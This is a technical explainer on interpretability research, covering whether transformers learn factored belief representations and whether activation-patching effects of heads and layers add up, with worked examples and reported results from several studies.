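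When several hidden variables run in parallel, a network could encode the beliefs about them in two ways. For two variables with two states each, a joint code stores a probability for each of the four combinations. These probabilities add up to one, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored code stores only the probability that each variable is in its first state, which takes two dimensions. If the beliefs about the two variables are independent, the factored code loses no information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint ones.

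The gap between the number of dimensions the joint and factored codes need widens quickly as variables are added. If variable n has dₙ states, the joint code needs d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions, while the factored code needs (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). For five variables with three states each, the joint code needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored code needs 5 × 2 = 10.

The factored code uses the additive kind of factoring, in which the activation is a sum of one vector per variable. The joint code consists of outer products, so the names can mislead.

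### Five independent factors

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) proposed the factored world hypothesis in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Under this hypothesis, transformers tend to learn a factored code, with a separate, perpendicular subspace for each factor, even when a joint code would allow better predictions.

The training data combine five sources. Three are copies of Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. The other two are copies of Bloch Walk, a process with four symbols. Bloch Walk has no finite set of hidden states, but a vector with two free dimensions serves as its belief state, so the count of 242 dimensions against 10 still applies. At each step, the five symbols together determine one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The network receives only the token's arbitrary number, with nothing to indicate that it stands for five symbols.

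Shai and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on sequences of eight tokens. They measured dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations after the last layer. By this measure, the exact joint beliefs need 135 dimensions and the exact factored beliefs need 10. The network's activations started at about 100 dimensions, dropped below 10 early in training, and settled at 11.

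This network's residual stream was only 120 numbers wide, so it had no room for the joint code. A network of width 480 is the more convincing test because it did have room, and it gave similar results. Recurrent networks showed a less sharp preference. One of width 32 used about 10 dimensions, and one of width 64 used about 16.

To find each factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one factor while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the average for each fixed setting, and computed principal components. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions. This near-match mainly shows that the subspaces share few directions. Shai and colleagues read it as a sign that the subspaces are close to perpendicular, but two lines at 45° also span two dimensions. Their other measure, the average squared cosine of the angles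 between two subspaces, is better evidence. It fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, though only for the first two components of each.

Accurate prediction alone would produce part of this result. For independent factors, the log-probability of a token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five symbols. These sums vary in at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions, and the network computes them almost linearly from the last layer, so a low dimension there is not very surprising. The token embeddings, which come before any layer, are more informative. They also had about 12 sizeable dimensions, which separated the tokens by the symbols of individual factors.

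### When the factors are not independent

Some dependence between factors does no harm. In a second experiment, the sources formed a chain in which each source's transition probabilities depended on the symbols that earlier sources had emitted. The factors then influence one another, but each token reveals all five symbols, so an observer knows which probabilities applied to each source. If T₁ and T₂ are the update matrices for two factors after a given token, then

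(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂

where η₁ and η₂ are the beliefs before the token. Apart from rescaling, the right side is the new belief, and it is still a product. A factored code therefore loses nothing, and the trained network again used about 10 dimensions.

Noise is more damaging to a factored code. Suppose two independent hidden variables are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a token reports both values. Half the time, a noisy channel replaces the token with one drawn at random from all four. After the token (0, 0), the probability that both variables are 0 is 0.625, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.125. A factored code keeps only the probability that each variable is 0, which is 0.75, so it gives (0, 0) a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. It loses the fact that the token was either right about both variables or uninformative about both.

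Shai and colleagues passed their five-factor tokens through a channel of this kind, with noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the dimension fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. It then stayed close to 10 with noise of up to 5%, but grew slowly with more noise as the network learned to use the correlations. They conclude that transformers have a bias toward factoring, even when it makes them somewhat less accurate.

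The evidence for early factoring seems solid, but a bias toward factored codes is harder to establish. Learning the separate beliefs probably improves predictions much more than learning the correlations between them, so gradient descent might learn the beliefs first even without such a bias. The main noise experiments also used the 120-wide network, which can't hold all 242 dimensions. And the 95% threshold ignores the last 5% of the variance, which could contain information about the correlations.

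An analyst who examined one of these networks early in training would correctly find a sum of five separate terms, but would be wrong to infer that the beliefs about the five variables really are independent. At that stage, the network has not yet learned the correlations in the data. The analyst should therefore compare the decomposition with the network's own predictions, because comparing it with the true process would count the network's errors against it. The same decomposition could fail on a later checkpoint, after the network has learned the correlations.

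Whether factors end up in separate neurons, and not just separate subspaces, may also depend on which extreme values occur together in the data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied networks whose activations can't be negative and whose training penalizes large activations. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons each need an offset of 1 to stay non-negative, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the penalty. One neuron that sums the variables needs an offset of 2 if both can be −1 at once, which adds 4. If their sum never falls below −1.2, the offset adds only 1.44, so mixing the variables gives a lower penalty. In their experiments, removing data points where both variables were extreme made networks mix the variables far more than adding correlations that kept those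 points.

### Agents that respond to each other

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to loops in which each agent's output is the other's input. They prove that any process with two streams of tokens can be written as such a loop, so a factored description of such a process always exists, but it is useful only if the agents are simple. If the first agent has R states and the second has S states and X possible outputs, the joint code needs RSX − 1 dimensions and the factored code needs R + SX − 2. For a Mess3 agent coupled to an agent with two states and two outputs, the joint code needs 11 dimensions and the factored code needs 5.

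They also trained transformers on a game of telephone, in which up to five Mess3 agents pass symbols around a ring. For N agents, the joint beliefs have 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored beliefs have 8N, or 59,048 and 40 when N is five. The gap is smaller in practice because most of the joint dimensions contain almost no variance. To capture 95% of the variance, the exact joint beliefs need 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five agents. The factored beliefs need far fewer, and the networks' activations came within one component of the factored number. The residual streams had 120 dimensions, so almost all of the joint representation would have fit for three and four agents. Limited capacity is therefore a less likely explanation for the factoring here than in the five-factor experiment.

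#### Changing one belief at a time

A regression can recover a belief that the network doesn't use. In one of the loops, it recovered both agents' beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 from a network that had not been trained at all. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore tested whether changing one belief changes the predictions as it should. They first fitted the last layer's activation h as a sum of one term per agent:

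h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the exact beliefs. They then took a belief b₁′ from another sequence, added E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the activation, and let the network finish its prediction. The target was the exact prediction for an observer who holds the beliefs b₁′ and b₂. The score is 100% if the edited network matches this target and 0% if it comes no closer than the unedited network. In the table, SNS is a hidden Markov model with two states, and fractal2 is another.

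| Loop | Belief changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 and fractal2, in either order | either | 97% to 99% |
| Mess3 first, SNS second | Mess3 | 74% |
| Mess3 first, SNS second | SNS | 90% |
| SNS first, Mess3 second | SNS | 69% |
| SNS first, Mess3 second | Mess3 | −41% |

In the last row, the edit moved the prediction away from the target. Removing the part of the edit that lay in the other agent's subspace raised that score only to 14%. Overlap doesn't explain the failures, because the subspaces also overlapped substantially in the loops where the edits worked. Ehrlich and colleagues did not determine the cause. The successful edits show that a network can use two beliefs separately without storing them in perpendicular subspaces.

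The test covers only the computation after the last layer, which consists of a normalization and the conversion to token probabilities. The edits therefore don't show whether earlier layers also update the two beliefs separately.

#### Hiding one agent's tokens

In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's tokens from the network. An observer then has to infer what the hidden agent did, so its beliefs about the two agents depend on each other. The exact beliefs need 8 dimensions when all tokens are visible and about 22 when one agent is hidden. The trained networks' average rose from 16 dimensions to 27 or 28, with an increase in all ten comparisons. At an 80% variance threshold, however, there was no consistent difference.

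Networks that received less information needed more dimensions. Ordinary text probably resembles the case in which information was hidden, since much of what influences a writer is never written down.

### From synthetic data to language models

These networks are tiny, their data are synthetic, and the researchers knew which beliefs to look for. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai report that belief geometry appears most cleanly when the initial weights are small. Because real training text comes from many sources, they also studied sequences that each come from one of two Mess3 models. Each part of the belief state (w₁η₁, w₂η₂) is then the product of a source's probability, w, and the belief about that source's state, η. A regression recovered this vector with an R² of about 0.985 from a trained transformer and 0.45 from an untrained one, so the network seems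 to encode an interaction between the two beliefs when the data require it.

Gradient descent doesn't always produce factored codes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained by gradient descent to draw a single image with networks evolved through an open-ended search. Both drew the same image, but only the evolved networks came close to a factored representation. This is a reason not to generalize too quickly from the transformer results, though it doesn't contradict them, because drawing one image is very different from predicting sequences.

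Large language models appear to encode belief states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with long sequences from hidden Markov models and recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. They leave processes with several factors to future work.

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) is the closest test of factoring in pretrained models. It uses documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. The two factors are the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. Across ten models, the interaction between the factors accounted for 10% of the variance in the group averages, on average. Exactly additive data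 would give about 5% because of sampling noise, and shuffled labels gave about 50%. The code was therefore close to additive, but the two factors' subspaces were not perpendicular. The smallest angle between them averaged 54°, compared with 80° for unrelated subspaces.

Removing the language subspace eliminated 84% of the above-chance accuracy in decoding the language count, but only 3% of that in decoding the topic count. Shifting an activation within a count's subspace usually changed the decoded count as intended. But when Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted the language count from one to two, the models' preference for English or German did not consistently change more than it did after a shift of the same size in the topic count. They edited only one token at a middle layer, so later layers may have recovered the true count from earlier tokens. Or the models may not use these subspaces to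 predict the next language.

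## Intervention experiments on heads and layers

In an intervention experiment, a researcher changes the activation of one head or layer and measures how the network's output changes. Adding up these measurements is valid only if each component's effect doesn't depend on the state of the others. This additivity of effects on the output is different from the kinds of additivity tested so far.

### Activation patching

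Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another input. The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Given "After Anna and Paul reached the park, Paul threw a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and record the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Paul".
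2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with three different names, and save the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one head's output with the saved one. All later components recompute from the changed input.
4. Record the new logit difference. The drop is the head's effect on this prompt.
5. Average the effect over many pairs of prompts, and repeat for the other heads.

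Noising runs the model on a clean prompt but replaces one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one clean activation. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or an average.

Researchers then rank the heads by their effects and treat the top ones as a circuit, a small set of components supposed to explain the behaviour. They may also use a head's effect to predict what happens when another part of the circuit changes. Both uses extrapolate from an experiment that changed only one head while the others received the clean prompt.

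### The two-component contrast

Testing additivity for components A and B takes four runs. If Y(A) is the output with A patched, Y(A, B) the output with both patched, and Y(∅) the output with neither, the contrast is

I(A, B) = Y(A, B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(∅)

It is zero if the effect of patching A and B together equals the sum of their separate effects. The formula has the same form as the check for an additive mean, but the two factors are whether A is patched and whether B is patched.

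Suppose head A writes a = 2 in favour of the right answer. Head B, in a later layer, writes b = 2 − a, the amount A leaves missing. The output is a + b.

| Heads removed | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. The contrast is 0 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −2. Ranking heads by their individual effects would put both at the bottom.

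Everything in this example is linear, and the interaction arises only because B reacts to A. If the researcher removes A but holds B at its clean output of 0, the output falls to 0 instead of staying at 2, and the contrast becomes 0 − 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. The contrast therefore depends on whether B recomputes or stays fixed when A changes.

Other interactions remain even when B is held fixed. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the output is the product of two activations, so shifting them by δ₁ and δ₂ adds a term δ₁δ₂ that neither shift produces alone. Attention contains many such products.

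### Backup heads in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, some heads compensate when others are removed. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output in the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

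Gong and colleagues prove that, in an intact network, a dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same lack of effect when removed. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions of every order with the removed heads, so researchers don't have to measure each interaction separately.

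This ranking placed a random backup head above a random non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The backups evidently respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

### The interaction inside a single patch

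Even a patch to one head contains an interaction, because the rest of the network acts as the second component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive this from four runs. Let Y(r, h) be the output when the head has state h and everything that bypasses it has state r, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

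and subtracting the second from the first gives

INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The noising effect, which most studies report, is therefore the denoising effect plus an interaction. The denoising effect, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call "pure", also depends on context, because it is the head's effect when the rest of the network runs on the corrupted prompt.

They also show when the interaction is negligible. If δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts and δ_B is the change in what bypasses it, then

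INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction vanishes if the head or its bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers are linear in that region. It should also be small when the two prompts are similar.

The measurements mostly fit this account. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising correlated at 0.996 in a grammar task whose prompts differ in a single word. In the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used new names. With new names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15.

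The table shows effects in logits for four heads from the IOI task with new names, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
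| L10H7 | pushes against the right name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but noising it on a clean prompt does little harm. Noising L5H5 does much more harm, but restoring it alone doesn't help because the heads that use its output still have the corrupted prompt. Neither ranking recovers the whole published circuit of 26 heads. Noising ranks L9H9 only 12th, and denoising places eight of the nine heads that detect the repetition outside the top 26.

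Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from programs, whose true circuits they know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or input pair in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that works on these networks may therefore still fail on a trained network that has interactions.

### Sets of components

The effect of patching a set of components together equals the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, so nobody can measure them all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the combined effect of these terms for a few sets.

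Patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.4 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.1 when the circuit was already patched, so the contribution of those heads depended on whether the circuit was patched.

In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start. Ablating feed-forward layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 24% more than the sum of the two separate drops.

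The results for the backup heads are less clear. One backup head, L11H2, switched from hurting performance on the task to helping it when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers, but three of the four backups that most resemble name movers hardly changed. Gong and colleagues set the removed heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from corrupted prompts, so the amount of backup may depend partly on which intervention is used.

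*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) removed a head and a feed-forward layer together in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The relative size of their interaction ranged from 0.066 to 0.327 in the three cases where the test applied. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten IOI heads and found three, including L9H9, that single-head patching barely detected but that contributed in pairs.

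*Perturbation Probing* (2026) defends adding up the effects of separate ablations, at least for individual neurons in feed-forward layers. It ablated pairs of important neurons, 184 in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. On each of 16 prompts, it compared the sum of the pair interactions with the shortfall left by the single-neuron effects. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so the paper treats the interactions as noise. However, with 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. A low correlation also doesn't show that the individual interactions are small.

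### Interactions that single-site patching misses

More data can't always make up for patching one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove this for idealised connections. Suppose the outputs of A and B are single numbers a and b, with clean values a₀ and b₀, and B depends on A through b = ma + c. Patching A moves the network along this line, because B recomputes. Patching B leaves a at a₀. In both cases the term

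λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero. Two theories of the output that differ only in this term therefore make identical predictions for every single-site experiment, whatever the value of λ. They disagree only when the researcher sets both components.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single-site patching leaves undetermined. A cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients, but the two lines that single-site patching reaches provide only seven independent constraints, so 30% of the dimensions remain undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. Jointly patching all combinations of four values per component would determine every coefficient.

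The result depends on how A influences B. If the connection is a normalization step, single-site patching can miss only polynomial terms of degree five or higher. If it is a softmax or a gate, single-site patching misses none. Real networks combine all of these, so single-site patching is unlikely to miss an interaction completely, and Kadu and colleagues found no such case among cubic polynomials in trained models. A weaker version of the problem remains if an interaction is tiny in all the states that single-site patching reaches.

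Kadu and colleagues checked for this in 185 runs, 117 on GPT-2 small, 42 on Qwen3.5-9B and 26 on Qwen3-8B. In each run, they patched the outputs of two attention layers, using 448 single-site interventions and 256 joint ones. They reduced each output to one number, estimated m and c from the recorded states, and computed the mean square of the predicted interaction term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) for both sets of states. The mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single-site patching in 171 of the 185 runs.

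This ratio measures how visible the interaction would be if the network had it. It doesn't show whether the network has it, because the calculation uses the model's outputs only to exclude runs in which they barely varied. A ratio of ten is also less remarkable than it sounds, because some random polynomials reach it. The predicted term did beat 95% of random ones in 180 runs, but many of the runs share prompts, and Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data. When they grouped the runs by model, task and prompt, 28 of the 38 groups had ratios above ten in every run.

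### The four-point test

To find out whether an interaction exists, Kadu and colleagues propose measuring it directly. Let u and v be replacement outputs for A and B, and let 0 stand for a head's own clean output. The four-point contrast is

T(u, v) = Y(u, v) + Y(0, 0) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v)

The interaction between two heads or layers, A and B, is zero if B's effect stays the same after A changes. Ordinary patching measures B's effect only with A unchanged. Measuring it with A changed takes two more runs, and in each the researcher changes A and also sets B's output to a chosen value.

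The test on GPT-2 small used a head that steers attention away from the repeated name as A and a name mover as B. Across 31 runs with 256 joint states each, the median typical size of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Individual states could deviate more, and the largest contrast in each run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates. One criterion was a typical contrast below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. In the first experiment, that range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so the criterion would allow a contrast of up to about 6.5% of the typical effect. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

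These small contrasts are compatible with the interaction of −2.281 for L9H9 because the two experiments measure different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the head's whole context, while Kadu and colleagues changed one other head. The four-point test also fixes the name mover's output, so it leaves out the main way the earlier head influences the name mover, by changing where it attends. Fixing the output in the example with heads A and B likewise reduced the contrast from −2 to 0.

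The test is hard to replace with a statistical model. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to the single-site data and used it to predict the contrasts. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero for every contrast.

### A lower bound on non-additivity

A researcher who has only single-component effects and the total effect can still look for signs of non-additivity. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, does this for scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The residual is

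R = TE − Σᵢ m̂ᵢ

where TE is the total effect of changing the input and m̂ᵢ is the measured effect of component i. Sampling noise alone would make R nonzero, so Kendiukhov subtracts a margin based on its standard error:

lower bound = max(0, |R| − 1.96 · SE(R))

If the total effect is 1.0, the separate effects add up to 0.2 and the standard error is 0.1, the bound is 0.8 − 0.196, or about 0.60.

The bound on the non-additive part of the effect was positive in 10 of 16 pairs of runs on immune, kidney and lung cells. Noise alone would make it positive in about one pair. The median ratio of the bound to the total effect was 0.725, so the non-additive part often made up most of the effect.

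The bound can understate the interactions, because positive and negative interactions cancel in R. But R also includes any effect that passes through components missing from the sum, and it counts an effect twice if it passes through two patched components in a row. Both can happen even in a linear network. The sample is also small, with 16 pairs from six runs, and Kendiukhov calls for validation at a larger scale.

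### Effects and covariances

Patching contrasts measure how the later layers respond to activations, including combinations that no ordinary text produces. None of these experiments tests whether the activations have a separable covariance, because that depends on which activations occur together across texts.

Separable covariance and additive effects can each occur without the other. Suppose two heads each have two features, and all four activations are independent with variance one. Their covariance is separable, but if the output multiplies a feature of one head by a feature of the other, the heads' effects interact. If the variances are instead 1.1 and 0.1 in a checkerboard pattern, as in the earlier two-by-two example, and the output is the sum of the four activations, the covariance isn't separable but the effects add exactly.

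Researchers therefore can't use a likelihood-ratio or whitening-based test to determine whether single-head effects can be added. Additive effects also don't justify a separable model of the activations.

### Small interventions

One defence of additivity is that the effects of small interventions add up. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) treat a patch as a small vector added to the residual stream at one layer and position. For a smooth network, shrinking two such vectors tenfold reduces their separate effects about tenfold but their interaction about a hundredfold. In GPT-2-style models, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez found a limited range in which the response was close to linear, and gradients predicted the effects of patches across layers and positions.

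The argument is sound, but an ordinary patch replaces a head's whole output, and that change may be far outside this range. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted outputs, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The argument also applies only to adding a vector, not to replacing an activation. In the example where B writes 2 − a, replacing B's output overrides its reaction to A, so the contrast doesn't become negligible no matter how little A changes.

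Researchers can keep patches small by choosing similar prompts, but this changes which heads they find. If the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect the repetition should change little. With noising, all four induction heads, including L5H5, then fall outside the top 26. When the corrupted prompt uses new names with no repetition, L5H5 ranks second.

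## Errors of interpretation when separability fails

A factored description can look convincing even when the activations don't factor. Masak and colleagues warn that wrongly assuming a separable covariance can bias predictions, classifications and uncertainty estimates. Wrongly assuming that averages are additive leads to similar mistakes.

### Factors that match nothing in the data

The flip-flop algorithm returns a position factor A and a feature factor B whether or not the covariance is separable. Hoff, McCormack and Zhang (2022), in *Core Shrinkage Covariance Estimation for Matrix-variate Data*, describe what these factors are when it isn't. For an array X with mean zero, p positions and q features, they solve

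A = (1/q) E[X B⁻¹ Xᵀ],  B = (1/p) E[Xᵀ A⁻¹ X]

These are the flip-flop equations with an expectation in place of the average over texts. They have a solution for every positive definite covariance, and all solutions for a given covariance have the same product A ⊗ B. This product, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter, is the separable covariance closest to the given one. The fit approaches it as the number of texts grows.

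Written out entry by entry, A is a weighted average over features:

Aᵢₖ = (1/q) Σⱼₗ (B⁻¹)ⱼₗ Cov(Xᵢⱼ, Xₖₗ)

An average need not match any of the things averaged. Suppose an analyst records two features at two positions. The features are uncorrelated with each other, and each has variance 1 at both positions. A slow feature has a correlation of 0.9 between the positions, and a fast one has a correlation of 0.1. Solving the equations gives:

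| Feature | True correlation | Fitted correlation | True variance | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.9 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.72 |
| fast | 0.1 | 0.66 | 1 | 1.64 |

The two features have equal variance, and neither has a correlation of 0.66. The slow feature's fitted variance is lower because A⁻¹ gives little weight to variation that the two positions share, and most of the slow feature's variation is shared. This low fitted variance then increases the slow feature's weight in A, which pulls the fitted correlation above the simple average of 0.5.

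The same arithmetic applies with the axes swapped. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 at one position and 0.1 at the other, the feature factor gives 0.66, which is wrong at both positions. If the correlations are 0.8 and −0.8, the fitted covariance is the identity matrix, which omits the strong correlation at each position.

Common robustness checks don't reveal the problem. Restarting the algorithm gives the same product because the solution is unique. Estimates from two halves of the data also match because both converge to the same wrong values, and adding more texts only narrows the confidence interval around those values. A better check is to estimate the correlation between positions separately for each feature. Real features probably differ in this correlation, since Luo and colleagues found that features lose their persistence at very different rates.

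### Averages that hide an interaction

The additive decomposition can fail even more completely. Suppose half of the texts read ABAB… and half read BABA…, and an activation is v when the current token is A and −v when it is B. Then

X_ct = s_c s_t v

where s_c is 1 for texts that start with A and −1 for the others, and s_t is 1 at odd positions and −1 at even ones.

| | Odd positions | Even positions | Average |
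|---|---|---|---|
| Texts starting with A | v | −v | 0 |
| Texts starting with B | −v | v | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Song and Zhong's decomposition, the global mean, the position term and the context term are all zero, and the residual contains all the variance. An analyst who ignores the residual would conclude that neither position nor context matters, although together they determine the activation exactly.

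The averages also depend on the mix of texts. If three-quarters of the texts start with A, the average is v/2 at odd positions and −v/2 at even ones. Position then accounts for 25% of the variance, although the network hasn't changed.

A separability test wouldn't detect the problem here, because the covariance across texts is the Kronecker product ssᵀ ⊗ vvᵀ, where s is the list of position signs. The residual's share of the variance does reveal the problem, so an analyst should report that share before interpreting the other terms. In this example, adding the current token as a factor would explain all the variance.

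### Roles that hold at only some positions

Researchers often summarize a head by its average effect and then give it a role, such as "supports the right answer". This table shows the contributions of three imaginary heads to the right answer's score, in logits:

| Head | Position 10 | Position 20 | Position 30 | Position 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
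| R | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

All three heads have the same average, but only P supports the right answer at every position. Q supports it at one position, and R works against it at half the positions.

An additive model gives every head the same profile of 2.67, 1.33, 0 and 0, although no head has that profile. In an analysis of variance, position accounts for 52% of the variation, head for none of it, and the interaction for 48%. An analyst who looked only at the head term would treat the three heads as interchangeable.

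An average can also depend on which positions it includes. Leaving out position 10 lowers Q's average from 1 to 0 but doesn't change P's. Anyone who assigns a head a role based on its average should therefore also report the values at individual positions, or at least their range. Even those values may change when other heads change, as the patching experiments showed.

### Rankings that reverse

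A separable approximation can produce the wrong ranking, even though rankings can survive large errors in the underlying values. Sweeney (2026) found a case of this in *The Geometry of Updates* for Fisher alignment, which measures whether training on two tasks would push a network's weights in similar directions.

For the last layer of a classifier, each example's gradient is a ⊗ e, where a is the activation entering the layer and e is the error in the output (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer). The Fisher matrix of task i is

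Fᵢ = E[aaᵀ ⊗ eeᵀ]

The alignment of two tasks is the cosine similarity of their Fisher matrices, with each matrix treated as a long vector. The factorized proxy uses the K-FAC approximation Mᵢ ⊗ Γᵢ, where Mᵢ = E[aaᵀ] and Γᵢ = E[eeᵀ]. The proxy alignment is then a product of two simpler similarities:

proxy = cos(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) × cos(Γᵢ, Γⱼ)

Sweeney defines the non-separability ratio as the exact alignment divided by the proxy. It is unrelated to the non-separability index of Masak and colleagues. The ratio is 1 if activations and errors are independent within each task. If the ratio were 0.5 for every pair, each exact alignment would be half its proxy, and the pairs would stay in the same order. The order can change when the ratio is low for pairs with a high proxy. For example, a pair with a proxy of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.4 has an exact alignment of 0.32, so it ranks below a pair with a proxy of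 0.5 and a ratio of 1, which has an exact alignment of 0.5.

Sweeney compared the two measures on two image classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50). Each pair consists of two versions of the same classifier trained on the same dataset.

| | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 75 |
| Mean ratio | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Range of ratio | 0.35 to 1.11 | 0.15 to 0.99 |
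| Correlation of ratio with proxy | −0.85 | +0.88 |
| Correlation of proxy with exact alignment | −0.34 | +0.98 |
| Rank correlation of proxy with exact alignment | −0.30 | +0.69 |

On the vision transformer, choosing the pair with the higher proxy would tend to select the one with the lower exact alignment. The proxy worked well on ResNet-50, even though the mean ratio there was further from 1. The average departure from separability therefore doesn't determine whether the proxy preserves the ranking of pairs.

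The evidence that the proxy reversed the ranking is modest. If the 40 pairs were independent, a correlation of −0.34 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to −0.03, but they are not independent because they come from only 20 trained networks on four datasets. The correlation of −0.85 arises partly because the proxy is the denominator of the ratio. It is safer to conclude that the proxy was useless for ranking these pairs than that it reliably reversed their order.

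In six small networks, the difference between the Fisher matrix and its Kronecker-product approximation was on average 34% as large as the Fisher matrix itself. By Sweeney's worst-case bound, an error of this size could change an alignment by up to 1.36. Alignments lie between 0 and 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any accuracy here, and the analyst has to compare the proxy with exact values on some pairs.

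### Reading too much into a test result

Rejecting separability also does not prove that a factored description is useless. ResNet-50 is one counterexample, and the vision transformer provides another. For the transformer, a different product of two similarities had a correlation of 0.79 with the exact alignment. This product replaced the activation term with CKA, a common similarity measure that subtracts the average activation first. Part of its success came from errors that cancelled. The similarity of the errors alone had a correlation of 0.78, so the activation term added little.

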